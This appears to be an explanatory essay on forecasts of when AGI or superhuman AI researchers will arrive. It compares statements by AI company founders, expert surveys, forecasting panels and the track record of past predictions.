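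The February date comes from running the group's model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Before METR's report, even in Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. When an observation is that unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3, and if 80% of that were due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2. Someone who found 1.7 very unlikely in August should therefore suspect that the truth is towards the lower end of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

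Mowshowitz also expects very fast progress, but he does not go as far as their forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Naam's figures from real laboratory work

Naam thinks the forecasters are extending the wrong graph. He uses OpenAI's figures on real research tasks, and similar ones that Google has begun to publish, to calculate how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting the capabilities index into METR's time horizon are 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as his Google figure.

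Some of this gap was expected. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and METR has estimated that an expert in the relevant field might finish them in as little as a tenth of the listed time. That could explain a factor of ten, but not 33. If the gap stayed constant at 33, or about five doublings, it would only push the forecast dates back by about 20 months, at 4 months per doubling. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

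This is the best evidence against an early date, because it comes from the work that AI would have to take over. But four months is a short time to measure a trend, and OpenAI changed its method during the series. Also, if researchers hand over messier tasks as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models become much more useful.

Using AI for short tasks can also speed up work a lot. Suppose a researcher gives an AI twenty 15-minute jobs, which would take her five hours, and it gets sixteen right. If she checks each one in two minutes and redoes the four failures herself, she spends 100 minutes and works three times as fast. So Naam's 16 minutes and METR's doubling could both be correct. METR measured how quickly the models improved, while the OpenAI figures measure how long a model can safely work alone. A company where people still check each 15 minutes of work can speed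 up a lot, but it can't let its AI researchers work alone, as a superhuman AI researcher would have to.

Naam's other objection is that the feedback is too weak. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another at least as large. In a loop with a fifth of that strength, the gains die away, so a gain of 10 points leads to a further 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. With a tenth of the strength, the total is 11.1. Naam made this estimate before METR's report, and a 1.7-fold speed-up suggests that AI now helps more than he allowed for, though it doesn't show that each gain is producing a larger one.

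Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI has been improving faster but that each unit of improvement has cost more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam takes their analysis to mean that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because companies also spend money on experiments, staff and running the AI systems that assist them.

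The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI research is like mathematics. Models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 88 hours in 2026, and he expects a similar jump in AI research, where persistence also helps. But results in AI research are harder to check. A model can check a line of proof with very little compute, while testing whether a new training method works on large models requires training a large model.

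### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil agrees that machines will do everything people do, but he has argued for later dates. In April 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the same month he gave about 2045 as his median for AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. In an online discussion in November 2023, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra had each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil and Kokotajlo both accept that neural networks will learn to do anything humans can do, so that belief can't explain the 36-year difference between their medians.

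They disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Erdil points out that networks gained only a few broad abilities, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, while training compute grew enormously. He expects the abilities they still lack to require further large increases in compute, and thinks companies can't sustain the recent growth for long because of limits on money, chips and electricity. He also doubts that AI researchers could get around these limits by thinking harder, because they need compute for experiments. He expects AI to automate the economy piece by piece, with progress in AI depending on growth in the wider economy.

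Kokotajlo thinks AI only has to get good at AI research. Once it does, it can develop the abilities it still lacks, and companies can run huge numbers of copies on chips they already have. Better researchers also need fewer experiments, because they can tell which ones are worth running. His group's forecasts therefore extrapolate "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, as well as coding speed.

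Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five for people to plan it, write the code and study the results, and five for the computers to run it. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff report, their part shrinks to 0.4 days and the experiment takes 5.4. Research then goes 1.85 times as fast, which is close to what METR found. But even if the people's part took no time, the computers would still need five days, so speeding up that part alone could at most double the speed of research, which is Erdil's bottleneck. If the AI researchers also chose their experiments so well that they needed only a quarter as many, research would go more than seven times as fast on the same computers, as Kokotajlo expects.

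METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, which favours Kokotajlo. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. A better test will come in 2027. If Erdil is right, Anthropic's staff could go from 12 to 24 times as productive, while the speed-up in the example would rise only from 1.85 to 1.92. If Kokotajlo is right, the capabilities index should soon be rising at well over twice its old rate.

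## How founders and researchers state their uncertainty

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave medians for the same milestone, so readers can see how far apart their forecasts were. Founders of AI companies usually speak more loosely, and their statements commit them to very different things. They say that AGI might come within their lifetime, or in two to three years, or that their company is most of the way there.

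### "Within my lifetime"

When Sutskever wrote in 2019 that AGI might arrive on a timescale relevant to his lifetime, he was 32 and could expect to live about another fifty years. If he had no idea which decade it would arrive in, he could have given each of the next five an 18% chance and left 10% for later or never. He would then have been 90% confident that AGI would come in his lifetime, but would have thought it unlikely in any particular decade. Nobody could have proved that prediction wrong before about 2070. He actually claimed even less, since "might" fits a 10% chance as well as a 90% chance.

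A forecast this vague can still be a good reason to found a company now if the company needs a long time to get ready. Suppose a laboratory needs ten years. On the same numbers, if it starts now, it will be ready in time in four out of five of the cases in which AGI comes within fifty years (72 points of the 90). If it starts ten years later, it will be ready in time in only three out of five (54 of the 90).

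Brockman gave a related reason in *Greg Brockman*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that general intelligence "will happen at some point" and that inventors can't hope to create something nobody else ever would. Without Einstein, he suggested, relativity might have taken another 20 years. But inventors can set the conditions under which a technology is born. For anyone who believes this, being 20 years early is a smaller mistake than being one year late. The plan Hassabis recalls pitching to investors in 2010 didn't include a date either. According to McDowell (2026), it was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

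This reasoning is insufficient because it applies equally well in any year. Someone in 1960 could have spread the same 90% over the next five decades and founded a laboratory that ran out of money long before the technology it was preparing for arrived. A founder therefore also needs evidence that the present is different. For Brockman and Sutskever, that evidence was the progress of deep learning since 2012.

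### "Cannot be ruled out"

People who say that AGI soon can't be ruled out give it a probability above zero, or above whatever level they think is worth worrying about, but they rarely name that level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) at least makes clear how uncertain its forecast is. It cites "tentative extrapolations" that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and mentions that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. It concludes that even full automation of AI research in the next few years "should be taken seriously".

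People who put the chance at 5% or at 60% could all sign that sentence. Its wording is useful for a group that wants governments to prepare, because preparing may make sense at either figure, but it doesn't give a date to plan around.

### Ranges of years

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, both gave a range of 5 to 20 years. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, Bengio called his a 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence. If he split the remaining 5% equally, he gave a 2.5% chance of arrival before 2028 and the same chance after 2043. Hinton was less confident in his range but didn't say by how much, so we can't calculate the chance he gave of arrival before 2028.

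A range that starts from "now" also moves with the calendar, which makes Hassabis's forecasts hard to follow. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away and that "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* and Exame (2026) both report that he had shortened an estimate of three to five years. But Tom's Guide also lists a figure of five to ten years from December 2025. He had said "probably three to five years away" as early as January 2025, in an interview that *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes. Turning the ranges into dates makes them easier to compare:

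| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | Around 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's newest forecast is two to six years earlier than his December 2025 forecast, but it is no earlier than his January 2025 forecast because it falls inside that range. He moved his forecast later and then moved it back, so "nearer and nearer" describes only the last year of his forecasts. In May 2023 he was already saying that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

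### Medians and full distributions

Legg is the only one of these founders to have published a full probability distribution. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and put its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028.

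For a log-normal distribution, the median follows from the other two:

median = mean^(2/3) × peak^(1/3)

Counting from 2010, Legg's forecast for human-level AI has a mean of 18 years and a peak at 15, so the median is about 16.9 years, or 2027. His expected date could therefore correctly be given as 2025 (the single most likely year), 2027 (the year by which he gave it even odds) or 2028 (the average). According to TIME, he rounded this forecast to a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2011 interview.

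He has since changed the milestone to minimal AGI, which only has to match a typical person at cognitive tasks. In December 2025 he gave it a 50% chance by 2028, and on 25 November 2026 he put the chance before 2028 at 65%. The change is larger than 15 percentage points because a year had passed without minimal AGI. Suppose that in 2025 he meant a 50% chance over the next two years, with the same chance each month if it hadn't yet arrived. After a year without it, the chance for the remaining year would have been 29% (1 − √0.5). To get from 29% to 65%, he would have had to find the events of 2026 about four and a half times as likely if minimal AGI was going to arrive before 2028 as if it wasn't.

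The blogger Scott Alexander gives a good example of a complete forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone who hears only the median, 2034, would miss the 25% chance by 2027, which matters to a government that needs three years to pass a law. He says the early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the dates after 2045 depend mainly on his being "fundamentally wrong about everything". He separately gives a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives.

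### Forecasts with a condition

Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Legg assumed in his old forecast that there would be no nuclear war. Such conditions are reasonable, because a forecaster may know a lot about AI and little about politics, but people can easily leave them out when they repeat the date.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one. If she thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. She could truthfully say both that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown and that it probably won't arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's group urges companies to slow down, so it hopes the no-slowdown condition won't hold.

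### "70 to 80% there"

In the spring of 2026, Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). This is an estimate of progress rather than a probability, so it implies a date only if we assume a rate of progress. OpenAI started in December 2015. If it made 70 to 80% of the progress needed in a little over ten years, then at the same rate it would need another 2.6 to 4.4 years, reaching AGI between late 2028 and autumn 2030. Brockman expects faster progress than that, since he also called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years. But if each further step towards reliability takes as much work as the one before, as Karpathy found with self-driving cars, the remaining work could take longer than the work done so far.

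Grace and colleagues used a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They asked researchers what share of the way to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when they asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Both calculations depend on knowing the endpoint, and Gary Marcus denies that we know it. He argues, in Buntz's account, that the mind has many parts that work differently, and that only one of them predicts sequences. If he is right, progress on the tasks that networks do well is a poor measure of how much is left. Brockman's own endpoint is fairly close. He expects AGI to remain "jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

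### The founders' dates side by side

Among the current heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes closest to giving a probability distribution. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% sure of getting what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years, and that he had a fifty-fifty hunch it would take only one to three. He assigned some of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories.

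Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was vaguer. In 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possibly "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or well after 2032. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. The words "might", "a couple" and "early versions" each make that forecast harder to disprove. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, made a much firmer prediction when he told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year or, at the latest, the next. Hinton repeated a range of 5 to 20 years in August 2025, and Sutskever gave Patel the same range that November.

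| Person | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | "The AGI era", undefined | "Not unreasonable" to feel it has begun |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly about 2028 |
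| Amodei | February 2026 | AI better than Nobel laureates in most fields, in millions of copies | About 50% by 2027–2029, 90% by 2036 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2045 |
| Bengio | 2023 | Superhuman intelligence | 2028 to 2043, with 95% confidence |

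Hassabis's forecast for AGI is bolder than Legg's, although the two seem to agree on a date around 2028. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and he sets the bar for it at least as high as Legg does for full AGI. The Decoder reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrives in 2027.

Sutskever, Hinton and Bengio all made their statements before the results of 2026, and any of them might answer differently now.

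### Two questions, about 70 years apart

AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, the researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Because wording affects answers, Grace and colleagues ask about each milestone in two formats, assigned at random. Half the respondents are given probabilities and fill in the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half are given years and fill in the probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, and average the curves.

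They also ask about human-level performance in two ways. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about every task (HLMI) and 774 about every occupation (FAOL). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers before any curve-fitting. These are the medians:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
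| FAOL (every occupation) | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

For HLMI, asking for a probability instead of a year doubles the wait from 20 years to 40. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. The averaged curves reflect this in every survey so far:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
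| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Taken literally, the 2023 forecasts imply that machines will do every task, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people from 2047, but that some occupation cannot be fully automated until 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect society to leave such machines unused for several generations. Probably few do. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

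Adamczewski treats the two questions as measures of the same event and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also finds that other writers quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. His combined date is a fairer summary than either alone, but it doesn't show which question people answered more sensibly, and he is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement.

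The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or any of the AI proofs.

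Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Including more of these researchers would probably have made the forecast dates earlier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many optimists, since people tend to choose a field they believe in.

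### What an average hides

A group's average forecast can be far from what any of its members believes. If five researchers give full automation by 2080 a 95% chance and five others give it 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if all ten had said 50%.

The real answers about FAOL look like those of the divided group. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another near one. Opinions about HLMI are less polarised but still vary widely. When he combined the two questions, a quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

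A split like this also makes the average date unstable. If 51 out of 100 researchers are certain that full automation will come by 2060, and 49 are certain that it won't come before 2100, their average probability passes 50% by 2060. If two of the 51 switch sides, it doesn't pass 50% until after 2100. Some of the large swings in the FAOL date between surveys may have happened this way, without many researchers changing their minds.

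A minority of respondents who give low probabilities even for distant dates can keep the average low for centuries. The averaged FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities distorts the result more, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Methods of averaging probabilities differ in how they treat extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% when converted back to a probability. Adamczewski could not use it here because many of the fitted curves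 were practically at 0 or 1, and a single such value would determine the result. He chose the median instead, with very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

Readers can also mistake a precise average for agreement among respondents. The confidence band Grace and colleagues drew around their average curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to having nearly four times as many respondents, which made their estimate of the average more precise. The respondents' forecasts had not moved closer together. Adamczewski advises quoting two points on the curve and the range of opinion, and never the median year alone.

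### Panels, polls and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

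The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. People who quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not leave out the condition that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

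The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, because someone has to judge whether it has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of disagreement about whether it exists, should therefore answer 2045. Such questions can confuse even the people who run the survey. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panelists would say that AI progress by 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid would also have answered 23% if she expected that share of the panel to say it was. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

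A poll by the news site Cybernews found much earlier expected dates. From October 1 to 9, 2026, the site asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together that is 66%, so the median answer was three to five years. These percentages are shares of researchers, not probabilities, and someone who chose "within two years" might have been 40% or 95% sure. The sample is small, and the definition is much less demanding than that of HLMI, which requires machines to outperform humans at every task. But unlike any of the larger surveys, the poll took place after Astra's release.

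On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update forecasts, the predicted dates again differ by years depending on how general AI is defined. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A weakly general system has to pass a conversation test, do well on some exam questions, and learn an old video game. The requirements for a general system include passing a harder conversation test and controlling a robot that can assemble a model car.

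## How well such forecasts have done

People have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. One early failed forecast came from the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who in 1958 simulated a simple neural network, called the perceptron, on an IBM computer. At a demonstration that July, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that people could build brains that would "reproduce themselves on an assembly line" and be conscious of their existence.

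The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about the limits of such networks, which can't even compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. Extra layers solve this problem, but researchers also needed backpropagation and faster computers, and networks didn't clearly beat other methods at recognising pictures until 2012. Rosenblatt correctly predicted that networks would learn to see, but it took half a century longer than he expected.

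Researchers who wrote their programs by hand were just as overconfident. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to today's definition of HLMI. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. All three were leading experts with working programs, but they went wrong by assuming that the remaining problems were like the ones they had solved.

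### Usually about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the even-odds date if there was one and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 34 of the 95, was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed by 2012, and these also clustered around the same 16-to-25-year interval.

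Predicting AGI in twenty years may appeal to someone who wants to be working on something important but doesn't want to answer for the date before retiring. A forecaster can also sincerely repeat that prediction every year. If she thinks AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, her even-odds date is always twenty years away. But on her own figures, there was only a one in eight chance of going sixty years without the discovery, so by 2012 she should have suspected that 3.4% was too high.

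The study's most quoted finding is that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and it rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data never recorded who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Some people, such as Kurzweil and Moravec, therefore appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong has since sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

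| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people trying to build AGI gave the earliest dates. They may have known more, or only optimists may have gone into the field. The table can't show which explanation is right, because most of the dates were still in the future.

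Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law and found little support for it. The law holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Sutskever's "timescale relevant to my lifetime" might sound like an example. For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, compared with about 9 if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around it.

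They argue that the record is poor because experts develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI finds out. They add that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that mainly takes time and money, but bad at predicting insight. For example, nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. A forecaster who extends a compute trend to AGI must therefore first show that no new insight is necessary.

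### Four forecasts by developers

Forecasts about the next year or two can be checked sooner than forecasts of AGI. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent short-term forecasts by early September and counted four as misses. All four came from people who worked at AI companies at the time.

| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
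|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | US radiologists increased from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023 |
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | No such AI; Musk moved the date to 2026, then to 2027 |
| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | No clear change in what companies produced |
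| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Not reached by the deadline, even at Anthropic |

Hinton's forecast came with the advice that "people should stop training radiologists now". That was bad advice, since the United States now has a shortage of radiologists. The forecast is harder to grade. Hinton said that networks would do better than radiologists, but AI Forecast Ledger graded whether networks had replaced radiologists. By 2021 networks could match radiologists at spotting particular conditions in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

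In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't define "the code". The blogger jessicata marked the forecast false in *2025 in AI predictions* and refused to count lines, because a simple script can print millions of useless ones. A commenter replied that lines were the natural thing to count. A fair compromise is to count the share of code that a company actually adds to its products. Anthropic put Claude's share of that code at more than 80% in May 2026, so even Amodei's company had probably not reached 90% eight months after his deadline, though it had come close.

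He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he was not forecasting that AI would do 90% of the work. In the same conversation he predicted, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that in two, three or maybe four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. The four years end in March 2029.

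Musk has revised his forecast each year. In 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything" and said that if it didn't come that year, it would come "next year for sure". That deadline is the end of this month, but he had already replaced it with a new forecast in January 2026.

Altman's forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because he used the word "may", but he also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies". Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of what ChatGPT would do that year. These tasks are simpler than the expert work in Altman's other forecasts.

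The only hit in AI Forecast Ledger was the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did so that July, with 35 points out of 42. The prediction came from Yudkowsky, who has never run an AI company. He had put the chance at only "at least 16%" in a disagreement with the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had said 8%. Calling 16% a hit is generous, but other forecasters did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the same event a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%.

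### The forecasts that were too slow

The Olympiad medal was typical of the last few years, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October he compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public had been much too slow, and AI experts somewhat less so. Among his examples are these, with revenue "annualised", meaning that a company's current rate of income is stated as a yearly sum:

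| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
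| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came about 28 years earlier than that, although Claude didn't work alone. OpenAI had already announced a solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but nobody had formally validated it when Todd wrote. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected something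 like it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The survey's forecast is strange even apart from the outcome. In the same survey, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, so they apparently expected machines to do every task better than human workers twelve years before machines solved a famous problem. The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since people working without AI had solved only one of the seven problems. But they suggest that few respondents had thought about how the two milestones were related.

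Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misread low scores. On a test where steady progress multiplies the score, going from 2% to 4% takes as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

He found company leaders too optimistic, "and only a little". A listener would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this rule. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, the rule gives two to nine years, or between late 2028 and late 2035. This is only an illustration, because a rule that worked for six-month promises may fail for longer ones.

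Todd's review covers a single period in which progress was fast almost everywhere, so his examples are not independent tests. A forecaster who expected too much of everything would have looked good. Todd also has an interest in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he reports his own misses in detail. Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. An earlier survey asked 352 AI researchers about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with what happened over the following six years or so and judged the overall picture "just right".

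### How both records can be true

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. A 2012 forecast that it would come by 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2080 can't be tested yet. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were therefore too early, as they would have been even if most forecasters had chosen dates that were far too late.

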